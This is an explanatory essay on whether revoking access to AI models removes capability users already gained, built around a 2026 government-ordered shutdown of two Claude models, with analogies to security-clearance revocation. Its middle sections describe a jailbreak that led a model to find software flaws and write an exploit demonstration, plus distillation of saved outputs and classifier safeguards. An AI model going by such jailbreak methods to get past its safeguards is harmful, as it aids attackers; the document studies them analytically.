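# Whether access to an AI capability can be revoked once knowledge has transferred

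## What does it mean to revoke access to an AI capability?

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or service that someone already has. It differs from refusal, where the person never receives it. In artificial intelligence, the word usually means that a developer or government restricts a model already in use by closing a customer's account, removing an ability, or switching the whole model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the last of these for two Claude models.

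A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the leading commercial developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which users reach over the internet and which runs on a provider's servers, so each use needs the provider's consent. A capability, by contrast, is what a person can get done. At first, nearly all the capability a hosted model adds depends on access to the server, but after some months of use, the user can keep part of it without that access.

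Suppose a cook pays for an online recipe library. Over a year, the cook looks up sauces, prints the good recipes on cards, and learns to tell when caramel is about to burn. If the publisher then closes the account, the cook loses access to the library but can still make most of the sauces.

### The forms of access, and who can end them

How much access a provider can revoke depends first on how it granted that access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) present a grid of four access styles and the groups that might receive them. The styles are a chat window, a programming interface for getting outputs, a programming interface for fine-tuning (further training on new data), and a download of the weights.

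Every request made through a chat window or programming interface carries an account's credentials. The provider's server checks them, runs the model and sends back the output. The provider ends access by no longer accepting the credentials. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists revoking access among the steps a host can still take after release, which range from monitoring usage and limiting the rate of requests to updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A report that a provider "revoked access" may therefore mean that it removed one user, one ability or one model.

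Other parties may also control access. Many customers reach a developer's model through a cloud company. Google Cloud tells customers' administrators how to disable certain advanced models for their own staff, while Anthropic's terms still govern the use of Anthropic's models on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also provides for resellers, so access can pass from developer to cloud company to reseller to customer.

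Closing an account may not cut off its user, who may open another or spread requests over many. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use and found that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. That readiness holds only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate resources. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself.

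A vetted-user programme is hosted access with stricter entry requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes one for security work, with an invitation-only level for researchers who need more capable or permissive models. Members remain bound by the ordinary usage policies. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by September OpenAI was preparing a broad release of its Astra model in which only a limited group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) arranges such choices by risk, from promoting access to managing it to denying it by default. In a programme of this kind, revocation can mean that the user loses the restricted abilities but keeps the ordinary model. Relying on revocation is awkward here because the people who might lose their status have already worked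 with the strongest version.

With an on-site installation, the model runs on the customer's own machines, often because the work is secret. The customer can end the arrangement at will, while the provider's power is mostly contractual. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no kill switch for them, once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying this, because the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk for interfering in military uses, and Newsday described the filing as an effort to debunk that label. But the claim is consistent with how on-site installations work, since the provider doesn't receive the customer's requests and so can't refuse them.

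The last case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can take the file off a website, which stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. Toh and Jain conclude that a host loses all control over a copy once someone has downloaded it, and Kembery and Reed advise companies to be especially cautious before granting any access they could not later retract.

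| Form of access | The cook's version | Who can end it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | The library's website | The developer, a cloud company or reseller in between, or the customer's own administrators | Refuse the next request |
| Vetted-user programme | A locked section for professionals | The provider that runs the programme | Strike the user from the list; ordinary access may continue |
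| On-site installation | A machine in the kitchen that holds the library and has no outside line | The customer; the provider only by contract or an expiring licence | Delete or replace the installed model |
| Downloaded weights | A full copy of the library's files | Each holder, for that holder's copy | Delete the copy |

### Service, recognition and knowledge

Revoking access may mean trying to take away a live service, recognition by other people, or knowledge that the user already holds. A live service is easy to revoke because the provider can stop it by refusing the next request, without anyone else having to act.

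Recognition is a status that others grant because of a credential. Suppose the publisher also awards diplomas, and later strikes the cook's name from its register. The diploma still hangs on the restaurant wall, and an employer who never consults the register goes on trusting it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes similar certificates for high-risk AI systems. An issuer could suspend or revoke one after a serious incident, on finding that the supporting evidence was wrong, or when a system had changed beyond its approved scope. It would then publish the change in a log that outsiders can verify, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. The log makes a certificate's status easy to check, but it can't force anyone to check. Losing the certificate doesn't change what the system can do, only whether people who check will insure it or let it operate.

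Access is hardest to revoke when the capability is knowledge. When the cook makes a sauce from memory, no request goes to the publisher and no employer looks anything up, so nobody has a chance to refuse. A good test of any cut-off is therefore whether the next use of the capability still needs the consent of somebody who can withhold it. If it doesn't, the revocation has come too late for that part of the capability, however quickly the account was closed.

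### What the user keeps

Residual capability is what a former user can still do because of past access. It comes from transferred knowledge, which is anything useful that has passed to the user. Some of this is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, such as the cook's printed cards or an AI user's saved answers, working code, or list of flaws in a piece of software. Explicit knowledge is easy to pass on, so one cook can give the cards to another who never had an account.

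Tacit knowledge is skill that people or teams gain through practice and can't fully put into words, such as a cook's feel for when caramel is done. People usually learn it slowly by working alongside someone who has it. It can fade over time, and a team can lose it when that person leaves. A programmer who works with an AI model might similarly gain a better sense of where software tends to break. A user can also transfer knowledge to a second model by training it on the first one's outputs, which engineers call distillation. The second model can then handle requests that those outputs didn't cover.

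Revocation stops the new outputs, updates and help that continued access would have provided. How much this matters depends on the task. A person who needs a new answer at every step, each dependent on the last, loses a great deal, while someone who needed only one list and saved it loses almost nothing.

How people use a capability matters as much as how long they use it. A cook who looked up every recipe and memorised none will struggle after losing access to the library, while one who used it to learn to cook will hardly notice. The Pentagon faced dependence on a large scale when removing Claude from its classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who had come to rely on it would take much longer. Some of what those people had learned was how to work with one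 particular tool, a skill that loses value when the tool is removed. Heavy use before a cut-off is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that people will retain much of the capability afterwards.

The size of the effect also depends on the exposure window and on whether the user can find a substitute. The exposure window is the time between first access and effective cut-off, during which knowledge can transfer. A substitute is another source of the same capability, such as a rival library or model. When OpenAI launched its vetted programme, it expected that different providers would soon offer many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones. A substitute restores further supply and can also leave safety worse than before access was revoked, because the original provider no longer sees what the user does, and a user who moves to an open-weight model at home may have no one monitoring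 them.

### Why safety plans lean on withdrawal

Developers have reason to want the ability to revoke access to a model, because they cannot foresee everything users will do with it and their safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The company therefore combined safeguards with monitoring meant to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down.

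The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Act was still a bill in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress sat. Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off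 and when its use would be justified. Throttling, suspension and shutdown all act on a running system, which may be what is needed when a model has escaped its operators' control. When people misuse a capability, these measures can only stop the system from supplying more of it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives a clear early statement of the idea behind much of this planning. Structured access means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between user and model. One set of controls governs who may use the system and for what, and another keeps users from modifying or reproducing the system to escape those rules. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that does work when it runs. A developer that shares the information cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on, but it can withdraw a tool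 it has only lent, much as a building's owner can cancel a keycard. Hosting the model therefore lets a developer change the rules as it learns, "including revoking any capabilities that turned out to be unsafe". Shevlane allowed that a time-limited licence key might do something similar for a copy on the user's machine, though less securely.

The argument is sound as a comparison between hosting a model and publishing its weights, but it needs premises that Shevlane did not defend if it is to show what revocation achieves. The first is that the dangerous part stays in the tool. Outputs are information too, and everything Shevlane wrote about the irreversibility of sharing information applies to them. In one of the chapter's examples, Shevlane treated DeepMind's release of predicted protein structures for the virus behind COVID-19 as related to cloud deployment, because the model that made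 the predictions, AlphaFold 2, stayed on hardware outside the users' possession. If DeepMind had switched that model off the next day, biologists would still have had the structures.

Shevlane identified one way a capability can leak through outputs, which is that someone trains a copy on them, and proposed query quotas as a check. The chapter doesn't discuss the simpler routes of saved answers and acquired skill, where quotas help less because a single good answer may be enough. For withdrawal to work, it must also come before much has transferred. Shevlane valued reversibility because a technology's effects are so hard to forecast, but the same difficulty means that a developer will tend to discover a danger late, after people have been using the technology. The capability has to be scarce too, because if three other companies sell it, users who lose access can switch to one of them with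 little trouble.

### Four standards for "meaningfully revoked"

Someone who says that a revocation worked may be claiming any of four things.

The weakest claim of revocation is that the service has ended, meaning that the former user's next request will fail under any account, whether sent directly or through a reseller. Providers can largely verify this from their own records, which may be why they tend to claim only this much when they announce a cut-off.

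A stronger claim is that the user's ability fell. Testing it takes a comparison that no server log contains. Say the cook could make 10 sauces before joining the library and 60 with the library open on the counter, and can make 45 after the account closes. (The numbers are invented.) The residual capability is then 35 sauces, out of the 50 that access had added:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{45-10}{60-10} = 0.7$$

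The service ended completely, but the cook kept 70 percent of the gain. If a rival library brings the cook back up to 58 sauces, the cook's working ability has recovered to 96 percent of the gain, but only the 35 sauces count as residual. To measure this properly for an AI model, researchers would have former users work without it, compare them with similar people who never had it, and report separately how the former users perform with substitutes.

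The third standard is that harm became less likely. Revocation can meet either this standard or the second without meeting the other. A user's ability may drop sharply without affecting the one step that a harmful plan still required. Or existing users' ability may barely change while the overall risk falls, because the cut-off also shuts out everyone who had not yet learned anything. For a model with millions of casual users and a handful of dangerous ones, most of the benefit may come from shutting out those who had not yet learned anything, a group that shrinks with every week of the exposure window.

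The last standard is whether revocation delays the harm. Even if the harm remains just as likely in the long run, it may happen later because the user has to find a substitute or work out alone what the model would have supplied. The value of the delay depends on what others do in the meantime. A three-week delay gives software makers enough time to repair a known flaw if the repair takes two weeks, but helps little if it takes a year.

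## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models take away?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. By Friday night Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, and Fable stayed off for 18 days. The episode shows what cutting off a hosted model quickly and completely can achieve when users have had it for only three days.

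### From release to restoration

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept running. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users, and had wanted the model off the market for Americans too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear.

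Switching the models off took several hours. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute and logged the replies. The last reply arrived just before 9:58 pm, and the next request failed at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter. Willison had posted Anthropic's announcement at 9:01 pm, so anyone who saw it promptly had most of an hour to save work or ask Fable for more.

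On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Some defenders had never lost access to this class of model. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that a number of Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it was one of them.

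### Two accounts of the danger

A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the order. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a method that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would in effect give Mythos to anyone with an account. The two sides disagreed about how close Amazon's method came to doing this.

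David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted it lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

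Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the method was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic objected that such a finding shouldn't force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Outside experts mostly sided with the company. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Neither was neutral by then, since Moussouris was publicly criticising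 the order and Stamos had organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the administration to reverse it. Still, the administration never published evidence for the more serious account, and Anthropic wrote on 12 June that officials had given it their evidence only verbally.

### Weaker models on the same flaws

During the shutdown, Anthropic ran the most direct test of what such a revocation can remove by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had. All eight models that Anthropic names could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

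Kimi K2.7 matters most here because its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had published the weights. Even if Washington had ordered every American company to switch off every model that could do what the report described, anyone with a copy of Kimi and enough computing power could have kept doing it. If the comparison is right, a determined person could have replaced the two Claude models for these particular tasks on the same evening they were shut down.

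The comparison reveals much less about Mythos-level ability, because an easy task can't separate a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In its defence, the company said the jailbreak never reached that ability. That may well be true, but Amazon's report shows only what its researchers had extracted by the time they wrote it, and someone with more time might have got further. Anthropic could reply that thousands of hours of attempts by its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

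Anthropic ran the test itself, and it was a party to the dispute with a commercial interest in finding that Fable's output was ordinary. Its post leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts, the success rates and whether the weaker models got any hint about where to look. Success rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time, even though both "could" find it. The result is credible because it fits what Stamos and Moussouris said and because outsiders with Amazon's report could check it, but the missing details would make it stronger evidence.

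Outside security, the loss depended on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable scored 80.3 percent against 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5, according to Yellow's *Fable 5 Beat GPT 5.5 Before US Order Took It Offline*. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports almost no gap on another test, Agents' Last Exam, where Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent. A programmer with a hard problem may have lost the only tool that could solve it, while many other users could manage with the next-best model.

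### The model that came back

Fable was more restricted when it returned on 1 July than before Anthropic withdrew it. Working with the government, the company had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks the main model from answering certain requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

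Those false alarms occur because Anthropic sets such filters to block a band of probably innocent requests next to the dangerous ones, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only the requests in that band. Fable launched with a wider band than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic judged that Amazon's finding fell inside it. The fix blocks that behaviour more firmly, but it also hinders people who debug code for a living. Moussouris had warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

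The most lasting loss from the shutdown may be some of Fable's usefulness for security work, though Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8, can partly replace even that. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests. But Anthropic wrote on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, which suggests that blocked users will often get much the same answer from Opus.

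Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they judged both sets extraordinarily strong. If they did think so of the old set, the case for an emergency recall looks weaker, though Anthropic was reporting a favourable verdict on its own safeguards.

### What ended, what fell and what was delayed

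The shutdown worked, at least as a way to end service. The models stopped answering foreign nationals, and everyone else, within about five hours of the letter. In *Why the US Just Pulled the Plug on Fable 5*, the user rickhigh describes getting a notification that running jobs were failing.

Whether users' ability fell is harder to say, because nobody seems to have compared Fable's former users with people who never had it. The available evidence is anecdotes and files. Confluence (2026), a newsletter, had already published a piece written entirely by Fable, and the cut-off couldn't unpublish it. AI Blew My Mind's *Claude Fable 5* collected more than 25 things that people built in the first 72 hours. Its author had finished a project after months of failed attempts, then stayed up until 2 am listing other hard jobs for the model, with prompts ready to run the next day. The finished project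 survived the shutdown, but the jobs on the list had not been done.

That contrast probably holds for most users. Three days is long enough to finish and save some work but little time to acquire much skill, so the transferred knowledge would have been mostly explicit, in the form of code, documents and answers. It's also little time for a company to rebuild its operations around a new model. The research firm Forrester judged that this limited the direct damage to businesses, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an account of the episode on a personal website.

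Some people kept logs of Fable sessions. Glint Research posted a set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and another user, yp9211, posted a duplicate as *Fable-5-traces*. *Fable-5 SFT* contains 4,659 exchanges with Fable, reformatted for training a different model, and *Fable 5 traces* lists distillation research among its intended uses. So few exchanges probably could not pass on much of Fable's ability. But neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic could recall the logs by switching off a server, and each copy makes removal harder.

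The longer people have access to a model, the more knowledge they keep when they lose it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in early April, and that by the start of June they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. If the government had cut those organisations off too, they would still have had the list of flaws. That would help software companies repair their products, but it would be dangerous if someone else got a copy of the list before the repairs were done.

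Anthropic could have found out what Fable's users had obtained from the model. It required 30-day retention of their data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and on 12 June the oldest records were three days old, so none were due for deletion. An audit could have separated people who asked for recipes from people who obtained a working exploit. Closing the service does not take away exploits that people already have, but knowing who has them might allow somebody to warn the makers of the affected software.

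Whether the shutdown made harm less likely depends on what would have happened without it. If other models could supply the behaviour in Amazon's report, the effect on attackers must have been close to zero. The stronger argument for the shutdown is that for 18 days nobody could use Fable to search for a still undiscovered universal jailbreak that would have opened up Mythos's abilities. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. But the shutdown also hurt defenders, who lost the same tools unless they kept Mythos Preview. It also served as a warning to other developers, who might now remove useful security abilities from their models. Public evidence can't show whether the benefit outweighed these harms. Anthropic said in June that it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, which is mildly reassuring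 about the three days when the model was on but doesn't show what would have happened over the next 18.

Some officials may have wanted a delay all along. One told Axios, in remarks that Transformer repeats, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That aim differs from the one Sacks described, because patching a jailbreak makes the model safer to use, whereas hardening defences would limit the damage if someone misused it. When the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of two weeks' work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, and Anthropic described a new classifier. Neither said how much hardening had happened, so there's no way to tell whether the government used the delay for that purpose.

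A much longer shutdown might not have gained much more time. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable on key benchmarks ten weeks later, about five weeks after the cut-off. A model may do well on general benchmarks and still be well behind at the most dangerous tasks, so Amodei's estimate could have been right. But for ordinary work, a near-equivalent that American officials could not switch off was coming anyway.

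### The push for national models

Politicians abroad took the shutdown as a lesson about dependence. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) includes a statement from Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The model was only three days old, so those pilots can't have got far. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call for countries that others could cut off overnight. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable back and wanted the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models.

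Officials drew similar conclusions. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council said in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that France and Europe must build their own capacity for frontier research, and called for enough computing power to support European alternatives. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesman called the shutdown a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

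Much of this was already under way. On 3 June, nine days before the letter, the Commission had published a package of proposals with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade and a plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra, who called the package "very feeble". It also quotes Sandra Wachter of Oxford University, who doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race and preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

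RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that cut-offs of this kind encourage countries to develop their own models and to rely more on open-weight ones, even if these lag months behind the best. A government that has seen a foreign official switch off a hosted model has an obvious reason to prefer one it can run on its own machines. If enough governments act on that reason, each use of the power to revoke access will weaken it, because some customers will move to models that the next order can't reach.

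The logic is good, but RUSI's examples don't show that cut-offs are the cause. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. RUSI also cites SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Falcon in the Middle East and Singapore's decision to build its national programme on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Language, cost and national pride explain such projects without any action by the Commerce Department. RUSI also acknowledges that full independence is hard to achieve.

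### Did users actually move?

The quickest available check is traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. The site *Quantitative Analysis* tracked that traffic through June in tokens, the word fragments the industry uses to measure text. *Quantitative Analysis* gets some dates wrong and its numbers don't fully support its conclusion, but the numbers are useful. The last column below is the total of its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. GLM is a family of open-weight models from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

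| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | GLM | Four other Chinese vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, release and shutdown | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the claim in *Quantitative Analysis* that GLM took market share from Anthropic. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points from its peak, but that peak came in the week when users were trying Fable. Compared with the week before Fable's release, its share was down only 1.5 points, and its traffic had risen from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole market had grown. GLM seems to have gained mainly at the expense of other Chinese models. The combined share of the five Chinese vendors stayed between 66 and 68 percent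 in all four weeks, whereas a shift away from American models would have raised it.

GLM's rise is a little exaggerated too. The same site's daily figures show an older GLM model handling around 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2 percent of the total rather than zero. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 and 17 June, just after the shutdown. The investor Tunguz notes that use of open models on OpenRouter tends to surge with each launch as developers try the new model, so GLM-5.2 would probably have been used heavily in its first two weeks even without the shutdown.

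The longer-term shift to Chinese models, most of them open-weight, is large, but it began well before June. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in April that Chinese labs' share of the leading vendors' traffic had risen from 15 to 52 percent in a year. Park reports that Chinese models had taken at least 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February. The share kept rising after the shutdown and reached a record 58 percent by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026).

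The simplest explanation is price. Park says the Chinese models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the leading American ones. DigitalToday adds that several American companies had recently switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, which made customers notice what they were spending. Fear of another cut-off may also have contributed, but its effect can't be isolated from these figures because the price gap, the new billing and a run of strong Chinese releases all favored the Chinese models at about the same time.

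Spending data suggest an even smaller effect. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers paid in July for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Anthropic gained more ground among those businesses in July than any rival, rising 1.1 points to 43.5 percent. If the shutdown had badly frightened American customers, the effect should have shown in July. Thomson Reuters did move document-review work from Claude to a model it had built on Qwen, but its technology chief talked about cost and specialisation.

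None of this refutes RUSI, whose argument is mainly about foreign governments. Most of the evidence comes from American firms and from developers choosing a model by the task. If a ministry decided in June 2026 to stop depending on Washington, the change would take years to show up in usage data. Token counts also overstate how far people have moved out of reach of a shutdown. Someone who uses GLM through OpenRouter still relies on a hosted service and could lose it tomorrow. But unlike with a closed model, another host can run the same weights, or the user can download them and no longer depend on a provider that could be told to cut off access.

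## What does a person still hold after losing a security clearance?

Fable's users had the model for three days, while people who lose a US security clearance may have worked with secrets for decades. The government cannot make these people forget what they know, so over the years it has developed other ways to restrain them after their access ends.

### How a clearance works, and how it ends

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information. It makes them eligible for access, but doesn't entitle them to see any particular secret. The Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO, supervises the US government's classification system. ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* lists three requirements for access. The person must hold a clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement,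 and have a "need to know", meaning their official duties require the information. Whoever holds a secret must check all three before sharing it, so a colleague can refuse a request even if the person asking has a valid clearance.

When an agency withdraws a clearance, its security staff close the person's accounts on classified systems and collect badges, keys and documents. They also hold a debriefing, where they remind the person of duties that continue and ask for a signature acknowledging them, but the person still knows what they learned.

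After a person loses a security clearance, colleagues who check will find no clearance and should share nothing more. Revocation works well for secrets the person has not yet seen and for papers they hand back, but it does not remove what they remember.

### What restrains someone who remembers

The state relies first on a signed promise. ISOO's *Standard Form 312* (2000) imposes duties that last through the period of access "and at all times thereafter", unless the government releases the signer in writing, and it requires the signer to return classified material on request. One copy of the form was a prosecution exhibit at the trial of Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. The promise did not prevent that disclosure, though it presumably helped prosecutors show that Manning knew the rules.

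Criminal law backs up the promise, whether or not the person still has a clearance. The statutes that ISOO reprints for new clearance holders forbid passing defence information to unauthorised people, keeping documents after an official has demanded them back, and giving secrets to a foreign government. One, on codes and intercepted communications, also makes it a crime to use such information against US interests, even without telling anyone. Another protects the identities of undercover agents and applies to anyone "having or having had" authorised access.

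Prosecuting a leaker can reveal more than the original leak. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, explained that the law could require the government to confirm or add to the secret in open court, and that the possible damage sometimes ruled out prosecution. The government therefore also uses pre-publication review, in which former officials submit manuscripts so that their old agency can object before publication.

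Colby's letter was part of the evidence in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court settled what happens to an author who skips that review. Frank Snepp had worked for the CIA in Vietnam. He promised in 1968 to submit anything he wrote about the agency, made much the same promise when he left in 1976, and then published a book without submitting it. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still placed all the profits in a constructive trust, which meant Snepp had to give them to the government.

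The majority reasoned that an author can't judge alone what is harmless, because the CIA may recognise a clue to a source that the author would miss. They also thought the remedy would deter others because it was "swift and sure" and the government could obtain it without proving in court which secrets the book had put at risk. Justice Stevens wrote for the three dissenters that the agreement existed to protect confidential information, that Snepp had disclosed none, and that no statute or contract authorised so drastic a remedy.

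Stevens had a good point about fairness to Snepp, but the majority's remedy suits a state that can't retrieve what its former employees know, because it gives them a financial reason to use the review process. But it works only on people who publish for money. Someone who sells a secret to a foreign intelligence service, or posts it anonymously for nothing, has no royalties for a court to take.

All these measures work by deterrence, so the government has to know who the person is and be able to penalize them. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, has lived in Russia ever since, where American police cannot arrest him. But the government knew who he was and could still pursue his publisher. In 2019, a federal court ruled that the government was entitled to his earnings from a memoir because he had signed secrecy agreements and skipped the review.

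### What could revoking Oppenheimer's clearance protect?

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional official, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. According to Breaking Energy, President Eisenhower responded by ordering "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and classified information. The Commission suspended his clearance in December and voted four to one the following June not to restore it.

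If Borden had been right that Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent, cutting off his access to secrets would have been almost useless. Oppenheimer had known how to build an atomic bomb since before the first one was built. Howard Morland, a journalist who worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for a magazine article in 1979, has argued that Oppenheimer also knew that principle by the time of the hearing, and that it was the last real nuclear secret. A Soviet agent in his position would have passed on what he knew years earlier.

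The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954) against Oppenheimer cited defects of character, chiefly lies to security officers, and friendships with communists. It did not find that he was an agent. It framed the issue as his "continued access" to secret data, which is the right framing because the Commission could withhold future secrets but not what he already knew.

Zuckert (1954) noted in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that Los Alamos had gone on sending Oppenheimer reports on the most intimate details of its work on fission and hydrogen weapons. Other agencies also relied on the Commission's clearance when they wanted his advice, and each study he advised on would have shown him new plans. One government science committee had just written that it was planning a study for which his knowledge would be "of critical importance".

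The physicist Isidor Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he pointed out that Oppenheimer was a consultant, so officials could stop asking for his advice if they didn't want it. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire on 30 June 1954, one day after the Commission published its decision, and the Commission had rarely consulted him. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Campbell (1954) quoted the Commission's general manager, who counted three consultations in two years, each lasting two days.

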